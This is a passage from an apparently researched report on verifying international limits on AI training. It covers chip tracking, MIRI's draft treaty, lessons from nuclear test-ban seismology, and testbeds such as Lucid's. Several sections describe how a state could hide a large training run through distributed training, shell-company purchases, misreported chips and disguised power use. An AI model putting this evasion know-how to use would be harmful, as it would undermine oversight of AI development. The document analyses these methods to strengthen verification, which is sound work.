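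A company with enough fast fibre between its buildings can avoid this problem, and Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. But a secret project may not want to lay such cables.

With newer methods, sites exchange changes much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for many steps, and then the sites merge their changes. In experiments with DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, eight groups of chips exchanged changes only once every 500 steps. With models of up to 400 million parameters, this worked about as well as exchanging them at every step.

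In the example, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so with a 27-minute exchange the chips would work 76% of the time. If the developer compresses the changes to a quarter of their size, this would rise to 93%. The average traffic from each site would then be under 1 gigabit per second, which is unremarkable for a commercial data centre.

Public demonstrations of distributed training are still far smaller than the largest conventional runs. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. One of the largest public examples by 2026 is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that contributors trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger. Nobody has shown publicly that the methods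 work as well at that scale, and copies of the model tend to learn less efficiently as their number grows. But a government with 20 sites of 1,600 chips has an easier task than volunteers, since it controls every machine and can rent better links.

### Records, money and people

For sites too small to see from space, the verifier has to rely mostly on records and people. Koopmanschap and Barten rate this kind of information gathering as still partly effective at 100 chips, where all three physical methods fail. It also becomes less effective as sites get smaller, because smaller sites employ fewer people and produce fewer documents.

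Customs records can show that a region is importing many more chips than its declared data centres need. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks buyers of American weapons before and after delivery. A state can evade customs checks by making its own chips or by using older ones already in the country.

Banks could also report unusual purchases. At about $30,000 each, 32,000 H100s cost roughly $1 billion, which is hard for a company to spend unnoticed. But a buyer could split the purchase among 20 shell companies spending $50 million each, and a government can pay from a secret budget. Financial records are therefore more useful against companies and smugglers than against states.

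Whistleblowers could reveal a site that leaves no useful records. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering them money, legal help and a secure way to report. They cite a US programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total after the bank agreed to pay $415 million. An engineer on a secret government project would face much greater dangers than losing a job, and might need a way out of the country before a reward would be of any use.

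A large project is still hard to keep secret. If 1,000 people know about it and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 86%. With 100 people, it is 18%. Splitting a cluster over 20 sites makes it less visible from above but probably means more people have to know.

The state could stop its employees from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews. If inspectors interview everyone, an employee can reveal something without standing out by asking for a meeting. But the inspectors need to know whom to interview, and a government would leave the staff of a secret site off the list. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would therefore track where AI researchers work. Inspectors would then have reason to ask about a leading researcher who suddenly has no known employer.

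### Chips already sold or smuggled

The verifier could instead try to account for every chip. This is fairly practical for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes and packages most of them, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient for now, since a secret factory for advanced chips is not feasible and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection. However, they deliberately leave out legal and political barriers, and China is building its own supply chain, which it may not want foreigners to inspect.

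The chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 31 clusters of 32,000. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But a hidden cluster could be larger, because investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site.

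Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the total at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s but cites no source. The low end would be enough for three of the 32,000-chip clusters and the high end for 31. Adding these estimates to Epoch's unexplained millions could count the same chips twice.

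An inventory would have to be extremely accurate to rule out a secret run. If inspectors accounted for 99.8% of the world's chips, they would still be missing about 40,000. Sales records often name only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips, and an owner can report working chips as broken. The problem should shrink as old chips wear out, usually within several years, but better algorithms will make those that still work more useful.

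### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft would stop AI development well short of that point, and gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites. The United States and China would lead the agreement and other countries would join later. These are its main limits:

| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
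| Training a new model | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |
| Any permitted training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Owning a cluster outside a monitored site | At most 16 H100s or equivalent |

These limits are very low. The draft estimates that developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

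Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could monitor them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to shared sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

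The draft's plan for finding chips starts with the biggest clusters. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest would take up to two years. This schedule is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into a declared site.

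The reason for such a low limit on clusters is that it makes secret training slow. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. (MIRI assumes 50% utilisation and a faster number format, so each chip does 2.5 times as much work as in the 32,000-chip example.)

Distributed training weakens this protection. Nine clusters of 16 chips, which would cost about $4.5 million in total, could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on the same job, however slow the links are. It also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. Common training methods need 16 bytes per parameter, so this is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. Finally, the draft would restrict research on distributed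 training.

The memory limit would keep a trillion-parameter model from fitting in one small cluster, but a model the size of Covenant-72B would fit, and Covenant-72B's developers have already shown that slow links are enough to train it. The rule against clusters working on the same job would make the nine clusters illegal, but a verifier would first have to discover that they were cooperating. The draft is much stronger against a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take more than 800 such clusters to finish in 90 days.

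### Objections to its reach

The most practical objection to the 16-chip limit is that nobody knows how to find clusters that small in an uncooperative country. MIRI's team expects the limit to be difficult to enforce. It rates satellites as somewhat useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten rate them as failing at that size. For smaller clusters, MIRI's team relies mainly on whistleblowers, inspections and monitoring of the black market. Higher limits would be easier to verify. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP. At the rates in the example, a 90-day run of that size would need 320,000 chips and 450 megawatts, though it would also produce a far more capable model.

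The draft is also weaker on military and intelligence sites, where it would give inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. Governments may not sign without this concession, but a state would be most likely to hide a prohibited training run at these sites.

Others object to restricting research. In the 2026 conference version of the draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that without them, algorithms would keep improving until governments had to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also be sudden, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. The argument is sound if the aim is to keep a capability out of reach for decades. But banned research may need only a few people and small experiments,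 which are even harder to find than 16 chips.

Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. For anyone else, the new surveillance powers are a definite drawback with only a speculative benefit.

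The enforcement plans make errors in detection especially dangerous. A suspected data centre below about 10 megawatts may look much like a supermarket from above. The draft would allow cyber or military attacks on sites where there was credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, normally after other methods had failed. A council, initially of only the United States and China, would review each attack. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself, but countries without a seat could not.

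## What verification research did for the nuclear test ban

Governments have tried before to limit an activity that is hard to tell from a harmless one. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. American researchers got much better at telling the two apart over the next four decades, so the history of the ban is a good way to check whether verification research leads to agreements.

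### Explosions and earthquakes

In the 1950s the nuclear powers were testing bombs in the atmosphere, and people around the world feared the fallout. The Soviet Union wanted to agree on a ban first and on ways of checking it later, while the United States wanted to agree on the checks first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but eventually agreed to the study. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet side saw the resulting talks as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

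The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The scientists agreed that tests in the air or the sea would be fairly easy to detect from sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deep underground test gives off only seismic waves, and the scientists had data from just one, the Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

The only accepted way to identify an explosion was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some. Soviet scientists thought 100 to 110 monitoring posts would be enough. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170,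 intended to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The rest might need on-site inspections, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

The three governments stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. In January 1959 the Americans reported that the first movement of the ground had been difficult to read in new underground tests in Nevada. They now expected the proposed network to be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

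When American and Soviet scientists met to discuss the new data in late 1959, they disagreed along national lines. Their results depended heavily on which readings they counted, as Barth (1998) describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Americans used all of them and calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would have a seismic magnitude of 3.65, which 25,000 earthquakes a year exceeded. The Soviet scientists left out stations 1,100 to 2,500 km away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and calculated a magnitude of 4.2, which only 3,000 earthquakes a year exceeded. Later formulas that Richards and Zavales cite give 3.92 for Nevada, almost exactly halfway between the two, and 4.45 for the main Soviet test site.

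The Americans also presented a way to cheat, which was to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity. In theory, this would shake the surrounding rock up to 300 times less, so a 300-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton test. The physicist Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of a ban, defended the theory, so it was more than a tactic to block the treaty. But the method proved difficult to carry out. An American project to dig a cavity for a tiny test was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had cost more than that and construction had not started, even though the work did not have to be kept secret.

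### Project Vela

In March 1959 a panel of American scientists recommended a large research programme on seismic detection, and the Defense Department started Project Vela that September. Before then, US funding for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts the programme's spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. The yearly budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and rose to $16 million by 1987. The yearly budgets from 1970 onward add another $262 million, for a total of $464 million, not adjusted for inflation.

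Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations. Researchers found that putting instruments in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against background noise. But their most useful discovery was a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. Seismic waves travel both through the Earth's interior and along its surface, and explosions produce unusually weak surface waves. In data from Nevada, earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times as large, on average, as explosions with equally strong interior waves.

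With this method, seismologists could identify nearly every seismic event above magnitude 4.5. About 90% of those events were too deep or too far out at sea to be secret tests, and seismologists could identify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave. The first results appeared in 1963, too late to affect that year's negotiations.

The table shows how the estimates and capabilities changed. The yields in the last three rows were converted from magnitude using the later formulas for Nevada. They are rough, especially the last, which extends the formula to very small explosions.

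| Date | What seismologists could do, or expected to do | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Identify 90% of events with existing stations | 20 kilotons |
| 1958 | Identify 90% with the proposed Geneva network | 5 kilotons |
| 1959 | The same network, after the new American tests | 20 kilotons |
| 1963 | Detect most tests in volcanic rock with a planned US system | 2–6 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | Identify events worldwide at magnitude 4.5 | 5 kilotons |
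| 1971 | Identify tests in Nevada at magnitude 4 | 1.3 kilotons |
| Around 2000 | Detect events in Eurasia and North America at magnitude 3.25 | 0.15 kilotons |

Nobody built the Geneva network, but Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have worked about ten times better than the United States said was necessary.

### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists three things that had troubled the talks: doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over world opinion.

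When negotiations started again, the early results from Vela helped narrow the dispute. Researchers found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 they had thought, and that only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. The United States had been asking for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but lowered this to 8 to 10 in late 1962 and to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, who had been refusing any inspections, offered two or three in December 1962.

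There was also confusion about who had proposed what. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had already suggested a number that low. But according to Dean's account in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a Soviet deputy foreign minister had asked about two or three inspections.

The difference between three and seven inspections was significant. Suppose inspectors chose at random among 12 suspicious events a year. If one of the 12 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 25% chance of reaching the site and seven would have a 58% chance. If four were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 75% with three inspections and 99% with seven. Three inspections might therefore have deterred a series of tests, but not just one test. Inspectors also had to know where to look. When the United States exploded a three-kiloton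 device 350 metres underground in New Mexico in 1961, seismologists estimated its depth at 130 km, and the site lay outside the area that a Soviet proposal would have let inspectors search.

But neither government calculated its number this way. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, came close to admitting this in an April 1963 letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. They called the difference "real and substantial" but thought it should not be impossible to resolve.

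The two sides never resolved their dispute over inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not mention inspections or a monitoring network, because each country could monitor those tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty allowed underground tests, and over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them.

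### Obstacle or pretext

On one reading, verification was the real obstacle to a comprehensive test ban in 1963. The US arms control agency's official history (LBJ Library, *Comprehensive Test Ban*) says that differences over verifying an underground ban made a comprehensive treaty impossible. Richards and Zavales attribute much of the failure to the perceived weakness of seismology, and note that the leaders on both sides apparently favoured a comprehensive ban. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recalled that Kennedy was very disappointed not to get one (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*).

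The other interpretation is that verification gave both sides a respectable reason to refuse a treaty they disliked on other grounds. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, also quote Khrushchev's memoirs, where he says inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was relatively weak. More precise seismographs would not have changed either view. The New York Review of Books (1970) puts the sceptical case most harshly, calling disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion" and the 1963 treaty the outstanding example.

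Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections, so the word "pretext" is unfair to him. But agreeing on a number probably would not have been enough, because a comprehensive ban seemed to lack the votes in the Senate. The Soviet government also showed little interest in resolving the disagreement over inspections. When Kennedy sent a seismologist, Frank Press, to Moscow with the negotiators in July, Press's hosts said that every Soviet seismologist was away or unavailable.

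Later events also support the second reading. By the late 1960s seismologists had met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments took almost three more decades to agree on a comprehensive treaty.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Tests that large were easy to detect, but enforcing the limit also required each side to measure their size. This was difficult because the same explosion produces stronger seismic signals in some places than in others. According to formulas developed later, a 150-kiloton test at the main Soviet site would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who wrongly used the Nevada formula would estimate it at about 470 kilotons, about three times the limit.

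American analysts corrected for this difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the yields. The treaty required both countries to share data from past tests that would have helped settle the matter, but only after ratifying it. The United States was reluctant to ratify, partly because it doubted it could verify the limit.

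In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. This measurement did not depend on how seismic waves travelled to distant stations, so scientists could use it to check their seismic estimates.

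The two countries agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment had taken less than a year to arrange and carry out, and ratification followed two years later. But the cable method already existed, and the more important change was that Mikhail Gorbachev's government was willing to let American scientists and their equipment onto a Soviet nuclear test site.

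### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

Negotiations for a comprehensive ban resumed in January 1994 and produced a text in 1996. The talks worked by consensus, so a single country could block the result. According to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, Australia got around this by taking the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system has 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously, and the other 120 send it on request. Other stations record sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

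The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Some senators raised doubts about verification, but they also worried about maintaining American weapons without testing them. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

| Agreement | What research made possible | What politics decided | Time taken |
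|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ban, 1963 | Detection of tests in the air, the sea and space | Accepting a ban that left out underground tests | Four years from Eisenhower's first proposal of a partial ban |
| Threshold treaty, 1974 | Better estimates of yield | Opening the test sites and ratifying the treaty | 16 years from signature to entry into force |
| Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Identification of small underground tests | Negotiating after the Cold War; refusals to ratify | Up to ten years of research, then almost 30 to a text; not in force 30 years later |

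Politics caused most of the delay, but research still affected what governments could agree on. It reduced the number of inspections the United States asked for, and the threshold treaty would have been hard to enforce without reliable estimates of yield.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Research on AI verification could narrow disputes in the same way. Vela reduced the demand for inspections mainly by explaining innocent events, and a detector that reliably identified ordinary inference would leave fewer data centres to inspect.

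The early seismology also shows the risk of relying on small samples. In 1958 the experts based their conclusions on a single underground explosion, and within months the American estimates had become far too pessimistic. AI power-monitoring results from a single chip could be wrong in either direction.

The Lowy Institute also suggests that countries without a leading AI industry could help verify an AI treaty, much as Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, hosts 21 facilities in the test-ban network. The parallel is reasonable, although Australia's alliance with the United States would limit how much China trusted it.

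### Where it fails

The biggest difference between nuclear tests and training runs is that an explosion sends signals into other countries. In February 1962, the United States announced a Soviet underground test on the day it happened. Training a model sends out no comparable signal, and checking it requires access to the chips or their records. That access may expose secrets that seismic monitoring would not.

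Most of the events that seismologists had to distinguish from nuclear tests were natural, and earthquakes do not change to look more like bombs. The owner of a data centre, however, can alter both permitted and prohibited computing work to make them harder to tell apart.

Discovering a violation late would also matter more for AI than for nuclear testing. A country usually needs several tests to develop a new weapon and must then manufacture it, so other governments may have time to respond. A single training run can produce a finished model, which its owner can copy to other data centres before anyone finds out. War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other. A country that expects AI to give it a lasting lead has less reason to accept limits.

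A kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1996 as in 1958, so every improvement in detection lasted. The smallest test that seismologists could reliably identify fell from about 20 kilotons in 1958 to about 1.3 kilotons in Nevada in 1971, a fifteenfold improvement in 13 years. If the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year, it will fall fifteenfold in two and a half years. Research on AI verification would then have to progress about five times as fast as seismology did to keep up.

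## The research programmes proposed and under way

Amodo Design dates research on AI verification from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published in April 2020. They asked how AI developers could make claims that outsiders could check, and their suggestions ranged from independent audits to secure hardware and more precise measurement of computing power. They also called on specialists in computer security, hardware and cryptography to apply their skills to AI.

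The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reports that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) says that one start-up, Lucid Computing, has 50 people. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many of Lucid's staff do other work. IFP's figure seems more plausible, since a verification workshop that the Future of Life Institute organised in Berkeley drew about 40 people, some of them from outside engineering.

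*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) explains why the large field of computer science called verification does not solve the problem of verifying compliance with a treaty. Engineers in that field check whether a system they control works as intended. A treaty verifier faces all the same technical problems but does not control the system, and so must also decide whether to believe what the other side reports.

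Trager also argues that safety research is not a substitute. If researchers discover how to make AI systems safer at any given level of performance, competing companies may use the discovery to push performance further, giving up some of the potential safety gain. A company that could check what its rivals were doing would have less reason to do this.

### Money and governments

Brundage now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, the 50 people in IFP's count would cost roughly $23 million a year. In October 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving gave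 about that much to one research organisation, Epoch AI, for general support. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists $2.74 million from March for a public tracker of data centres, which helps find large sites but does not show what their chips are doing.

Governments spend more on testing AI models. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts the annual budget of CAISI, the main US testing centre, at $15 million and that of the UK AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million. But neither budget is for verification, and IFP says no organisation has a mandate to ensure that verification technology can be deployed if governments need it soon.

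In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency paid for the 2025 reports on secure processors for AI chips. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the blogger tomsmilton, calls for a much bigger commitment, partly because British companies could sell verification equipment if every AI data centre eventually needs it. This is a reasonable argument for a government that wants a return on its money even if no treaty follows, but the bigger commitment is so far only a proposal. Elsewhere in Europe, a government-funded research institute is hosting Lucid's test site.

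It is less clear who would do this work in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Lee and Hedlin argue that China still has no specialised central body like CAISI, because several ministries and the internet regulator share responsibility for AI. An American agency seeking a Chinese partner for verification research would therefore have trouble identifying which body to approach. Participants in the Berkeley workshop thought that mainland China had essentially no researchers working on verification for AI treaties, though Chinese scholars have since co-written a paper on the subject.

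### What to build first

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, sets out the most optimistic agenda. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, yet conclude that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to use the recording devices and jointly verified data centre they propose, a scheme that later work on network taps builds on. They recommend research and changes in government policy now, so that later checks are cheaper and less likely to expose secrets. They expect some agreements to need major investments, while others could use existing hardware. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

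Baker and colleagues are more cautious about such devices because of the unsolved problems described earlier. Three of their six layers rely on people, and these could start soonest.

The Berkeley workshop led to a public call to build a "datacenter lie detector". Participants mostly agreed on a first version close to Cankaya's design, with devices added to existing data centres and a small secure cluster. They wanted to begin with small demonstrations made from off-the-shelf parts and were still working out the schedule. The call is mainly meant to recruit chip and network engineers, cryptographers, company founders, diplomats and funders. It claims that one person with the right skills can make a noticeable difference, which is probably true in a field of 50 people.

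IFP has the most detailed plan for who should do what. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, which would first decide which claims it wants to verify and when the tools have to be ready. IFP therefore leaves the deadlines to the consortium. It does give some prices:

| Proposal | Who would do it | Costs that IFP mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Test sites with advanced AI hardware | The consortium, using hardware donated by industry | More than $3 million for a rack-scale system; perhaps tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
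| Small prizes for well-defined problems | The consortium and CAISI, with philanthropic money | An earlier set of cryptography prizes paid out over $4 million |
| A contest between teams that try to cheat one another | The consortium | A cluster of under 1 megawatt for each team |
| A fully verifiable data centre | The consortium, industry and non-profits | No estimate |
| Complete prototypes | DARPA, the US military research agency | No estimate |
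| Basic research | The National Science Foundation | Could come from a $1.5 billion programme that already exists |

IFP suggests two subjects for the small prizes: recognising AI training from power and chip readings despite attempts to disguise it, and speeding up zero-knowledge proofs. Prizes suit these problems because the sponsor can state the goal precisely and pays only for success. The earlier ZPrize cryptography prizes produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, and up to 150 times in one case. Proofs of training can take about a thousand times as long as the training itself, so they would need a much larger improvement than those averages.

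In the plan's contest, teams from companies or national AI institutes would each run real AI work on their own small cluster. A megawatt can power about 700 H100s at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier. The teams would then sign mock agreements, such as a ban on training, and install whatever monitoring they could agree on. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

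IFP's proposed contest would produce evidence the field badly lacks, because in most published experiments the same researchers designed both the detector and the disguise. It would also show which devices a suspicious owner is willing to accept. IFP admits that no contest would match what a major intelligence agency might do against a real treaty. Contestants would also be unlikely to blackmail an engineer or plant a flaw in a chip factory, so IFP wants experts to look for such weaknesses on paper as well.

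Some of the mock agreements may be impossible to verify even in principle. One of IFP's examples would allow reinforcement learning only if it is meant to make a model better aligned with human intentions. An auditor would have to judge the purpose of the training, which rival governments could dispute however good the records were.

A verifiable data centre could easily be the most expensive part. As a rough guide, RAND estimates that a small data centre secure enough to protect AI models from spies would cost $37–50 million, and a full-sized one $277–345 million. IFP treats building a secure data centre as a separate project, because verification devices can give attackers new ways in. A company would therefore have to choose between the most secure data centre and the most verifiable one. This could become a serious problem, since governments would most want to check the same models that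 spies would most want to steal.

In case these tools are not ready in time, IFP also wants US intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring other countries' chips from outside. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives those countries no similar ability to check the United States.

### Lucid's test site

The most developed attempt to test a complete verification system against attack is under way in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to install verification devices in a working cluster at a research institute, which has agreed to have its staff try to defeat them. The first version uses two servers with eight H100 chips each and is meant to check where the chips are, how the owner is using them, and which model they have loaded.

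The system combines several kinds of evidence:

1. A small circuit board starts up before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware, gives the server a fixed identity and signs measurements of its power use.
2. The main processors and AI chips produce attestations of the software and model they have loaded.
3. A programmable network card and a traffic controller limit how much data can pass in and out. They record measurements of the traffic but not its contents.
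4. A separate computer compares all this with a signed list of the jobs that the operator claims to have run. It then issues a receipt linked cryptographically to the previous one, so that nobody can later remove or replace a receipt without leaving a trace.

For example, if the operator claimed to have run only inference but the servers used far more power than the listed jobs should need, the comparison in step 4 should reveal the discrepancy. To avoid detection, the operator would have to falsify several kinds of evidence and keep them consistent.

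The host institute decides how to attack the system and does not show Lucid the test plan in advance. Its team will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, fake power readings, smuggle data over the network and physically tamper with the hardware. Lucid has to fix what the team breaks. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, so neither can suppress an embarrassing result.

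Separating the people who attack the devices from those who build them is more valuable than any of the devices, because engineers tend to test their own system against the attacks they had in mind when designing it. Lucid cites a progress report by Amodo that rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of the field. According to the report, the algorithms for re-running AI work have advanced well, but the security of the computers that do the re-running, physical security, and ways of confirming that network taps are properly installed are not on track. Nobody had started trying to break a re-execution system. Lucid hopes to get some of these parts through adversarial testing within 18 months.

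Lucid's targets are for the system to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, detect when someone moves the chips without permission, and detect network traffic above an agreed limit. Lucid also aims to fix every serious security flaw that the attackers find.

Two of these targets are less demanding than they sound. An error of 10% on a run of 10^26 FLOP is 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lucid would also measure the error against standard benchmarks, whereas Kimpson and colleagues showed that an owner can hide extra work by choosing calculations that use less energy. The other target is to fix every serious flaw that the attackers find, and Lucid would meet it without fixing anything if a weak team found none.

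Lucid's account of the project gives plans and targets but no results yet. Lucid says it is not building a "treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody has worked out how to get from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. Even the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would need 4,000 servers of this kind, each with its own devices, and someone would have to check that every device was correctly installed. The two servers in the test hold sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

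Researchers who want to run their own tests have few places to do so. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free access to a site in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The site has one equipment cabinet, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will contain any AI chips. Researchers can still use the site to practise installing power meters and network devices.

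### A test that has results

Brundage's institute, AVERI, has completed a narrower experiment on how to test a company's model when neither side wants to share its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in August. The questions came from an unused part of an industry safety test, and Google had not seen them.

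The test ran inside a secure enclave on Google's computers. The two sides first used attestation to confirm that the enclave would run only code they had both approved. AVERI then sent in its encrypted questions, and Google sent in its encrypted model weights. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did a separate evaluation with its own private questions about harmful content in a local context.

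These tests show that a company and an outside evaluator can already do this with a commercial model, which goes further than promising to do it. But Google owned the machines and was cooperating. A rival government could not rely on the hardware or on the company's cooperation, and would still have to find out whether the company was running a different model elsewhere.

### Research with Chinese colleagues

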